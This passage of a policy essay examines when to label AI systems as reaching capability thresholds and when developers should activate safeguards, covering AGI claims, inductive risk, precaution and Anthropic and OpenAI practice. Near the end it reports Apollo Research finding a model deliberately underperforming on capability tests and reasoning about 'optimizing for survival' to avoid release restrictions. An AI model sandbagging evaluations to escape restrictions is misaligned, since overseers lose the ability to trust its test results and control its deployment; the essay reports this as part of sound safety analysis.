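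At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to judge whether Astra qualifies. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It had said at the launch of its benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it pointed out that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of what people do. Its definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, so even complete success on one kind of puzzle leaves most of the definition untested.

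ARC Prize acknowledged that the result was strong. It reported that, with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and OpenAI's launch post quoted the foundation's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The phrase "on the benchmark" limits his claim to what the evidence supports. Nobody has shown that Brockman is wrong, whereas Bloom showed that Weil was. If ARC Prize later decides that Astra did qualify, it can date the milestone to September 2026 and cite the scores it already has.

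### What a late label costs

One argument against waiting is that it can make people complacent, because many readers take "not yet" to mean "not soon". In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7, two leading models. "Not yet" was accurate then, but anyone who concluded that AI would struggle with such puzzles for years was wrong within months. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had expected that AI would continue to need more actions than people even where it succeeded, but Astra used about half as many.

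The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, found in 2026 that its median expert had also underestimated progress. If people are already slow to update, strict labels make them slower, while a slightly early label might prompt them to catch up. This is the best argument for a lower cut-off, but it holds only for a while, because people stop responding to early labels once some have proved false. A publisher worried about complacency could instead publish its scores promptly, along with how fast they are rising.

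Backdating a label also corrects only the history, not the decisions people made in the meantime, such as a ministry's choice to put off retraining programmes. The harm from a late label grows every month, whereas most of the harm from a false one comes at once. It makes sense for a publisher to wait a few weeks for an independent test, but much less sense to wait years for a proof that nobody could ever give. A publisher that waits that long will also lose credibility, because readers will have seen the ability for themselves.

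Forecasting is a harder case. People who run forecasting questions often need a milestone to settle them, such as "Will an AI system reach human parity in translation by the end of 2027?" An early label rewards forecasters who overestimated progress, and a late one rewards those who underestimated it. Either error makes forecasters' track records less reliable, and people use those records to decide whom to believe. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off for applying the label falls to 50 percent confidence.

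Backdating helps here only if the question allows for it. The organisers could wait six months after the deadline and then ask whether the evidence available by then shows that the system had reached the level before the deadline. A corrected date is not much use once they have paid out prizes or settled bets. So a publisher with a strict cut-off should say how strict it is, and people who settle forecasts should consider carefully before using its labels as their answer.

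### When money depends on the label

For years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI provided that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI was achieved (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a dispute. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement used a financial test, which required systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about 100 billion dollars. Profit is easier to check than general intelligence, but it is a different thing. A very profitable narrow system could meet the test, and a general system with strong competitors might never meet it.

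Microsoft (2025) published new terms in October under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would run until 2032 regardless.

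These terms changed what each error cost. A false positive would have cost Microsoft income and exclusivity, while a miss would have kept OpenAI paying. Given the same evidence, OpenAI therefore had reason to want a low cut-off and Microsoft a high one, which explains why they needed a panel. Either error would leave one company with money that should have gone to the other. If the panel weighs the two companies equally, the errors cost about the same and the cut-off falls to around 50 percent, the usual standard in civil lawsuits. Backdating also becomes expensive, since one company would have to repay the other.

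The AGI clause seems to be gone. Under terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison reads this as the end of the clause. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the September launch in which Brockman was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the panel. By September, OpenAI could say "AGI" without consequences under its contract, although this does not show that the contract had held its executives back.

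Siegler thinks that AGI has become a marketing term. If he is right, a company can gain from a false positive, at least in the short run, because the announcement brings attention and customers. A false positive could then be much less harmful to the company than a false negative, even while it remains much more harmful to the public. Labels should therefore come from bodies that do not sell the systems they grade, or at least from companies that let such bodies check the claim first.

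### Whether to publish a verdict at all

Each of these uses seems to need its own cut-off, which raises the question of who should choose it. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1950s as the problem of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner set out the best-known version of the argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner argued that no evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgment. *The value judgments of scientific acceptance rules* (2018) quotes a summary by the philosopher Roy Sorensen that gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99 as possible cut-offs.

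Rudner's argument means that no cut-off for a label is neutral, because each one implies a ratio between the harm of a false positive and the harm of a false negative. The publisher should choose that ratio deliberately, publish it and defend it.

Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to choices scientists make before reaching a conclusion, such as which methods to use and how to classify unclear evidence. In the translation dispute, for example, the Microsoft researchers' use of crowd workers and single sentences made a false finding of parity more likely before anyone had compared the scores. An evaluator who picks a harness for a model makes the same sort of choice.

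The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let others decide what to do with them, because accepting hypotheses is not the scientist's job. On this view, a scale should report probabilities instead of a rung, such as a 70 percent chance that a system is Competent and a 20 percent chance that it is Expert. A forecaster could then apply a cut-off of 50 percent and a cautious newspaper one of 83 percent. Probabilities serve a label's varied readers much better than a single verdict does, for the same reason that blood banks and clinics needed different cut-offs for HIV tests.

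Rudner anticipated the reply. Anyone who reports a probability of 70 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70 percent, and has to decide how much checking that hypothesis needs. He is right, but a mistake in that decision does less harm. Most readers would act the same way if the true probability were 60 percent, whereas a wrong verdict can mislead all of them.

One of the more serious practical objections to Jeffrey seems to be that probabilities depend on the base rate, which for new AI systems is largely a guess. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely from a system that has the ability as from one that lacks it. An evaluator who thought the ability 20 percent likely before the test should now report 71 percent, and one who thought it 2 percent likely should report 17 percent. The publisher can deal with this by printing the scores and the strength of the evidence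 separately from its own starting guess.

The other objection is that readers will turn the number into a verdict anyway. Within a few posts, people had changed "listed as open" to "previously unsolved", and headlines reported the 99.9 percent without mentioning the harness. If the publisher does not choose a cut-off, careless readers will choose one without considering the consequences of error.

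*Inductive Risk*, a survey of the debate, describes some positions in between. Isaac Levi separated accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it, and held that only action requires practical values. On this view, a label would need to meet only the standards of good inquiry, while a decision about a trigger would also have to consider the consequences of error. This supports using two standards of proof, but the argument weakens when a label has financial consequences, as it did in the Microsoft contract. Gregor Betz and others suggest that scientists can hedge a claim until they are nearly certain of it. For example, ARC Prize could immediately publish the claim that "Astra matches people on ARC-AGI-3 when it keeps its reasoning between turns" without making any judgment about AGI.

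A scale's maintainers could combine these approaches by publishing narrow findings and probabilities as soon as they have them, and assigning the label only when the evidence meets a strict cut-off announced in advance. Readers who need to act earlier could use the probabilities, and the label would very likely be true even when repeated without the details.

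## The case for acting on a hazard that is not yet proven

A publisher that doubts whether a system qualifies for a label can wait for better evidence, usually with little harm. But a developer that sells a finished model without classifiers while it gathers evidence is already treating the model as harmless. There are three main arguments for adding the safeguards first, on evidence that would be far too weak for a label.

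### Expected loss

The simplest argument has four premises:

- There is a real chance that the model has the dangerous ability.
- If it does, going without safeguards would do far more harm than needless safeguards would do if it does not.
- The safeguards would prevent a good part of that harm.
- The developer should take the course with the smaller expected loss.

The cut-off formula then implies that the developer should act at a probability well below one half, even if nobody believes that the model is dangerous.

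Other industries already set limits on small probabilities of harm. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. These limits apply to the probability of harm, whereas a capability test helps estimate the probability that a model has some ability, and it takes several more guesses to get from that to a probability of harm.

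Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a system and so accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Suppose that a model with the dangerous capability adds this much risk each year, that an attack would kill a million people, and that classifiers would stop half of the attacks. If a model has a 10 percent chance of having the capability, the expected preventable loss is 0.1 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 × 0.5, or 5 deaths a year. That strongly supports a safeguard that costs some money and refuses some questions. But if the increase in risk is one in a million, the loss is 0.05 deaths a year and the case is weak. Nobody knows which figure is closer. Much of the disagreement about weapons triggers is probably about the size of this increase, which depends on whether there are attackers who lack only what the model would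 give them.

The developer bears the burden of needless classifiers, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a miss, so a developer that minimises its own losses will choose a higher cut-off than the public would want. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about this and related problems. Participants generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold, and that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. These opinions are consistent with the developer's incentives, but the survey did not measure what companies do.

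### Harm that nobody can undo

A developer can lift a safeguard later but cannot recall stolen weights or a published weapon recipe. Economists have shown that this difference matters even to someone who is not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to build on wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Someone who preserves the land can still build after learning more, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. Preservation is therefore worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests, and economists call this extra value the quasi-option value.

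The argument applies to AI if a missed hazard does irreversible harm, the safeguards are reversible and better evidence is expected. Suppose that safeguards cost 1 unit a quarter, that a dangerous model without them does 60 units of harm, all of it through what attackers copy in the first few weeks, and that the model has a probability p of being dangerous. If the developer has to decide once for the whole year, safeguards cost 4 units and are worth having when 60p is more than 4, or when p is above about 6.7 percent. If a better test will settle the question after one quarter, the developer can add safeguards for that quarter and keep them only if the test finds the dangerous capability. The expected cost is then 1 + 3p, which is less than the expected harm of 60p whenever p is above 1/57, or about 1.8 percent.

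That drop comes entirely from irreversibility. If the 60 units of harm were spread evenly over the year, the developer could start without safeguards and add them after the test, losing 15 units if the model was dangerous. The cut-off would then return to 6.7 percent.

According to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, delay gains nothing if more information will not resolve the uncertainty. In the example, if the better test never comes, the developer pays for safeguards all year and the lower cut-off is unjustified. So a developer who adds safeguards early on these grounds should also say which test will decide whether to lift them, and when.

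Precautions can be irreversible too. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) lists sunk investments alongside global warming and altered ecosystems as irreversible changes with uncertain costs and benefits. A developer that removes a classifier can restore its old service, but it cannot recover money spent on a more secure data centre. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports adding classifiers early more strongly than building secure data centres early. It is strongest for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because the developer cannot recall them if a later test finds a hazard.

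### The smoke detector principle

People put up with smoke detectors that go off for burnt toast because they want detectors that will not miss a fire. Randolph Nesse, a physician who studies the evolution of the body's defences, thinks anxiety, pain, vomiting and coughing work the same way. He and George Williams described this smoke detector principle in a 1994 book, and he devoted a paper to it in 2001. The worked numbers used here come from his later papers.

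In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), Nesse imagines an impala that hears a noise behind a bush. Running away uses 300 kilocalories, while an impala that stays and is attacked loses 300,000 on average. If running gives complete protection, the impala should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 300/300,000, or 0.1 percent. At this cut-off, 999 of every 1,000 flights are from harmless noises, and Nesse regards these false alarms as normal products of a well-adjusted defence.

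Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, repeats the calculation with a 100-calorie response and a 10,000-calorie loss. The cut-off is then a 1 percent chance of a lion, and he writes that 99 percent of responses will be false alarms. This is true only of noises exactly at the cut-off. The impala also runs from noises that almost certainly come from a lion, so false alarms make up a smaller share of all its flights.

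His 2005 figures show how much lower the share of false alarms can be. He assumes a separation of d = 2 between harmless and dangerous noises, which are equally common. When a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as fleeing, the animal flees from 99 percent of harmless noises, but only half of its flights are false alarms. If just one noise in ten is dangerous, 89 percent of its flights are false alarms. The acceptable share of false alarms depends on the base rate and the quality of the test, so a developer cannot excuse a trigger that is nearly always wrong by citing the principle alone.

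Nesse also writes that a more sensitive detector "improves things only a little", but this is inconsistent with his own numbers. When he raises d from 2 to 4 in the last example, false alarms fall from 89 to 65 percent of all flights, which requires the share of harmless noises that cause a flight to fall from 91 to about 21 percent. He says this share stays the same, which appears to be a slip.

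The principle shows that a well-set alarm can be wrong most of the time. It adds no independent evidence that AI triggers need a low cut-off, because the impala's cut-off comes from the same formula once someone has estimated the harm from each kind of error. That harm is also much easier to estimate for an impala. Natural selection worked on countless encounters with predators, and the animal loses calories through both errors. Flight is over in minutes, while a classifier runs on every conversation for months. Fleeing also works, whereas attackers may get around a classifier. This matters because the rule that Nesse states in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of short essays, counts only the harm that a defence prevents.

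### When the cost of a miss has no limit

In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, on his website, Nesse calls the principle "really just a restatement of Pascal's Wager". Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite stake, and the usual objection to him applies here too. As the assumed harm from a miss grows without limit, the cut-off for triggering safeguards falls to zero, so every model triggers them whatever its test results. The reasoning also undermines itself, because someone could assume equally unlimited harm from the safeguards, for example if they blocked a question that would have led to a vaccine that stopped a plague.

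One remedy is to require a plausible route to harm, which specifies who would misuse the ability, what they lack now and how the model would supply it. Koessler and colleagues recommend mapping such pathways when setting capability thresholds. Without a route, there is no reason to think that turning the safeguards off makes a catastrophe more likely, so the enormous loss counts equally on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

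A plausible route to harm also lets us ask how quickly disasters become less likely as they get larger. If each tenfold increase in harm is 20 times less likely, each step adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total is only twice the first step. If each is just 5 times less likely, each step adds twice as much as the last, and the largest imaginable disaster adds more than all the smaller ones combined. Nobody has the data to say which pattern fits engineered pandemics. Requiring a plausible route therefore rules out far-fetched catastrophes but does not settle how much weight a believable one deserves.

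Another remedy is to require evidence about the particular model. A worry that applies equally to all models has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the probability at the base rate. Requiring a model to first do well on questions about laboratory work, for instance, excludes models that cannot reliably write a full sentence. The formula alone would justify safeguards before any test if the base rate and the harm from a miss were high enough. But the extra requirement helps in practice, because multiplying a guessed base rate by a guessed amount of harm mostly reproduces the guesser's original opinion.

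The size of the response can also vary with the evidence. Nesse treats coughing as a graded defence. Four coughs an hour use twice as much energy as two but probably do not clear an infection twice as well, so the best rate is the one beyond which more coughing is not worth the extra energy. Graded safeguards, from logging conversations to withholding the model, can stop at a similar point, but only if the possible loss has a limit, because with an unlimited loss a further measure is always worth adding.

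### Precautions that do harm

The precautionary principle, common in environmental law, is the idea that a lack of full proof is no reason to delay action against serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, among its best-known critics, argues that precautions create risks of their own, so a principle that forbids any action with a possible catastrophic outcome will forbid many precautions too. Applied strictly, he argues, it rules out every option, including doing nothing.

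In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner describe the American campaign of 1976 to vaccinate against a swine flu that never came back. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey had fallen ill, and one had died, from a virus resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford asked Congress for 135 million dollars to vaccinate the whole population, and many of the scientists he consulted thought there was little to lose. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when health officials suspended the programme because a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, was appearing more often among the vaccinated than among the unvaccinated.

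The expected-loss argument holds up fairly well in this case. The 1957 flu pandemic cost the United States about 7 billion dollars and 70,000 lives. If the vaccine would have prevented a repeat, about a 2 percent chance of one was enough to justify the programme's budget, even without counting the deaths. Lawsuits roughly doubled the programme's cost, which raises the required probability only to about 3 percent. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was plainly wrong, given what scientists knew.

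The choice of precaution was more questionable. One member of the vaccine committee had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until signs of a pandemic were clearer. This would have kept the option to vaccinate without committing to injections that could not be undone. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues reportedly dismissed the idea during a break because distributing the vaccine would take too long. Their concern was reasonable, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had been given out when the outbreaks arrived. But according to the minutes, the full committee never really discussed the idea.

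The philosopher Daniel Steel has replied to Sunstein that a precaution must be proportionate, which for him means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the standard of harm and evidence used to recommend it does not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing, among the consistent precautions, the one with the lowest costs and side effects. If the standard is a plausible route to mass death, a classifier for weapons questions easily passes the consistency test, because nobody has described such a route from the classifier itself. Steel's reply removes the paralysis only for people who look for a precaution's side effects as hard as they look for the hazard.

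American regulators came close to banning nitrites in the late 1970s. Nitrites preserve cured meat but can form carcinogens in the body. A ban would have raised the risk of botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning, so the Department of Agriculture instead lowered the permitted amount and required an additive that blocks the carcinogens from forming. Hansen and Tickner report that within a year after the department began monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the carcinogens.

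### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics often claim that precaution leads governments to regulate many harmless things. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim for the European Environment Agency in 2013, building on a 2007 journal article, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health*. They collected 88 cases that had been called regulatory false alarms. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 percent), that the risk did not exist.

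| Verdict on the alleged false alarm | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 |
| Action against one risk created or threatened another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four genuine false positives were the swine flu campaign, the warning label on saccharin, the reluctance to allow irradiated food and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn to guard against a crop disease. The saccharin label followed studies in which it gave rats bladder cancer, through a mechanism that does not appear to operate in people. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced.

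Their definition partly explains the low count. Proving that something is harmless is hard, and the international cancer agency had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" class. If research cleared all 32 uncertain cases, the number of false alarms could rise to 36. The definition also excludes the six cases in which one risk was traded for another, the ones that trouble Sunstein most.

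Most of the 88 cases came from four collections of alleged scares. They are a sample of accusations, not of regulations, so four in 88 is not the rate at which precautions turn out to be needless. Some false alarms may never have reached the list, because nobody has much reason to prove a product safe after a firm has abandoned it. However, while preparing an earlier report, the agency asked industry for examples and received no suitable ones, which suggests that clear cases are scarce.

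Hansen and Tickner offer another explanation for their finding, which limits what it can support. They think that regulators mainly try to avoid false positives, partly because courts and cost-benefit rules make it hard to act early. Such a strict cut-off should produce few false alarms and many misses, and the agency's earlier report consisted entirely of misses. The review's finding therefore applies to strict cut-offs, and a developer who lowers the cut-off should expect many more false alarms. The review can't be combined with the smoke detector principle to defend the same trigger, because false alarms were rare in the review but should be common under the principle.

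The review does support a modest point about the cost of false alarms. Three of the four did mainly economic damage, and Hansen and Tickner note that alternatives reduced it. For example, food producers who could not irradiate meat could still improve hygiene.

### When the balance reverses

False positives can do more harm than misses when a precaution slightly inconveniences many people and rarely helps. Nesse's example is the ban on parking beside fire hydrants. The chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a particular day is less than 1 in 100,000, and he suspects that towns would be safer if they rented out the spaces and gave the money to the fire department. A classifier that refuses a few harmless questions in every thousand could have the same problem, depending on how many people ask and how much each refusal harms them.

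A stronger response can also do much more harm. Fever helps to fight infection, but above a certain temperature it brings a risk of seizures, so Nesse concludes that the body should err towards too little fever. A developer faces a similar problem when deciding whether to withdraw a model that hospitals rely on, even if adding a light classifier to the same model would be an easy choice.

Cybersecurity is the hardest case because defenders and attackers ask for much the same help. Suppose that a capable model without classifiers would help attackers do 100 units of damage and help defenders prevent 40. Classifiers that cannot tell the two groups apart stop 90 units of damage but also block all the help to defenders, for a net gain of 50. If attackers can switch to another model, the classifiers stop only 20 units of damage, for a net loss of 20. In that case, even certainty that the model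 is dangerous would not justify these classifiers, and the developer would need a different safeguard, such as vetted access for known defenders.

During an attack, the irreversibility argument also counts against refusing. A biology student who is refused an answer can usually ask a librarian the next day, but a hospital security team trying to understand malicious code as it spreads may lose patient records before anyone reviews the refusal.

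## How developers switch on safeguards they are not sure they need

Between May 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened the safeguards on four new models without establishing that any of them had reached the relevant capability threshold. They often applied the same safeguards to later models. In this practice, called precautionary activation, the developer first gives the model quick tests that any dangerous model ought to pass. If the model fails, the developer treats it as safely below the threshold. If it passes, the developer adds safeguards while it studies the model further. The developer is then supposed to either confirm that the model has reached the threshold or remove the safeguards, but the two companies have seldom done either.

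### Tests that can only clear a model

The quick tests are rule-out tests, and a fail is much stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than a pass is that it has one. Suppose that 98 percent of models with the ability would pass such a test, and so would 40 percent of models without it. If a developer initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has the ability, a fail lowers that chance to under 1 percent, while a pass raises it only to 38 percent. That 38 percent is well above the 4.8 percent at which the developer in the earlier worked example added safeguards, but well below the 83 percent that the publisher needed for a label.

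Anthropic laid out the whole procedure in its policy of May 2025. It first asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed, which meant a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements in prompting and fine-tuning. If so, it ran a full assessment, ideally within about a month. To clear the model, Anthropic had to:

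- identify the most likely and most damaging ways in which someone could misuse it;
- produce strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills;
- show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get useful results from it, even with its safety training removed;
- forecast whether further tuning would change the results.

The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the case was good enough. If Anthropic could not show that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic warned in a footnote that this might continue for a long time with models that were "not demonstrably close" to the threshold. Activating safeguards under this policy was therefore not meant as a finding about what the model could do.

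To rule out the ability to automate research, Anthropic tested whether a model could independently do something easier, a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours. A model that could not do those tasks could not replace a researcher, so failing at them was enough to rule out the more advanced ability.

Google DeepMind adds an early-warning stage before it activates safeguards. In its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company reported that the model had passed the early-warning threshold for cybersecurity but had not reached the Critical Capability Level. It then sped up its work on safeguards because it thought a revised model might reach that level within months. A false early warning mostly wastes some engineers' time, so DeepMind can set the warning threshold very low.

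### Two activations over biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, then its stricter set of protections. The company wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed them but "could not rule out the need". Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks that stand in for weapons work, such as acquiring a virus. Some outside experts who tested it found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the ASL-3 threshold.

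However, the tests were only part of the reason. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to protect its next most advanced model this way, even if the model had not yet been shown to need it. It wanted the protections ready before they became necessary, and it expected to improve them with practice. The decision rested largely on the base rate, Anthropic's belief that the next model had a fair chance of being dangerous whatever its test scores.

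Anthropic described activating stronger protections for Opus 4 as proactive and said its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But in the same announcement, it also said the policy required these protections for any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic could freely reverse a voluntary activation, but it would have to make the full case for safety before reversing a required one. It said only that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, and gave no date for deciding.

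The main new protection was a set of classifiers that Anthropic trained on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. They targeted long, repeated help with making a weapon, because experts had told Anthropic that AI could add most to the risk this way. They did not cover single facts, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin. The company also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

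Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, treats the model as High in biology and chemistry but states that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The evidence was mixed. On questions about fixing failed laboratory protocols, the agent scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model but still below the median expert. On a set of virology questions, it did no better than its predecessors. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that mainly required searching the literature. The agent answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with the agent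 thought it could do days of research in minutes. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months, and thought beginners would still need practical laboratory skills.

OpenAI argued mainly that its previous models had already been close to High, and that several minor improvements could together carry a model over the threshold. This is a good reason not to compare each model only with the one before, since a developer who did so might never find a step large enough to act on. But the argument doesn't show which model should trigger the safeguards, because it would also have supported activating them for the previous model or the next one.

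Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a social media post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the company could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice, but that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as a precaution that other developers should copy. OpenAI soon applied the same classification to GPT-5's reasoning model, and again wrote that it lacked definitive evidence.

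### Three canaries in cybersecurity

OpenAI used rule-out tests more formally in February 2026, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The company had concluded from past cyberattacks that every attack that did severe harm needed three skills: finding serious flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do this at scale. It chose a test for each skill and set a pass mark, which it called a "canary threshold". The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes excelling on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one test, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI treated it as High.

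Only one test, the Cyber Range, showed a large change. In it, a model attacks simulated computer networks and passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed 8. The two models did equally well in contests to break into a program and find a hidden string of text.

On the consistency test, which uses known flaws in web applications, the new model scored 90 percent and the old one 87. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be chance. Yet OpenAI gave insufficient consistency as its example of why GPT-5.2-Codex had not counted as High. If this test kept the older model from counting as High, the two models' different classifications may be due to a few lucky attempts.

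A developer that acts only when a model passes every test is also more likely to miss a dangerous model. Suppose a dangerous model would pass each of the three tests 95 percent of the time, and the results are independent. It would pass all three only 86 percent of the time, so the developer would wrongly clear it 14 percent of the time. OpenAI's rule has a rationale, since a model lacking any of the three skills could not mount a severe attack, but a model can have a skill and still fail the test for it. OpenAI lists serious limitations of all three tests in the same document. Its safety advisers and leadership also considered other evidence, which may catch some of these misses.

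The security company Irregular got results that weighed against a "High" rating. In its evaluation, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. On simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, it had lower success rates than the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High. Irregular ran the models with different software, so the comparison is imperfect. Someone awarding a "High" label would probably have held off given this evidence, but OpenAI only had to decide whether it could rule out that the model was High.

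A rule-out test is also valid only if a model that fails it was trying to pass. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities, for example in biology and chemistry. In some cases the model wrote in its reasoning about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Hiding ability is especially dangerous here because a low score clears the model. OpenAI guards against a simpler version of the problem by counting refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

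OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly harmful requests and set up monitoring for suspicious activity. Users who often need its riskier abilities have to verify their identity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers also send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. A month later, the company extended High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

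### When the rule-out tests stopped working

Anthropic faced a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 but responded differently. A model reaches the AI R&D-4 threshold when it can do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. It would then need ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how the company had reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. But the newest models were scoring close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company could no longer use low scores to show that they were below the threshold.

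Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its own staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Five people at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly.

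A survey like this can support "not yet" on a label with a 50 percent cut-off. It can't serve as a rule-out test, because someone who thought the chance was 40 percent would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance". It also warned that following up only with the people whose answers implied more risk could bias the results, although it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it based that view largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate by itself.

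Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Read literally, its policy would have treated a doubtful case as crossing the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi accepted releasing the model under ASL-3 but wrote that the system for making such decisions "has broken down".

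Anthropic answered "no" but still did much of what a "yes" would have required. The model already ran under ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as Anthropic had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks after the announcement, a rewritten policy took effect with a different threshold for automated research, so Anthropic never had to settle the old question.

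### From "cannot rule out" to "meets" in 25 days

OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity covers models that can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended systems without human help. It also covers models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests.

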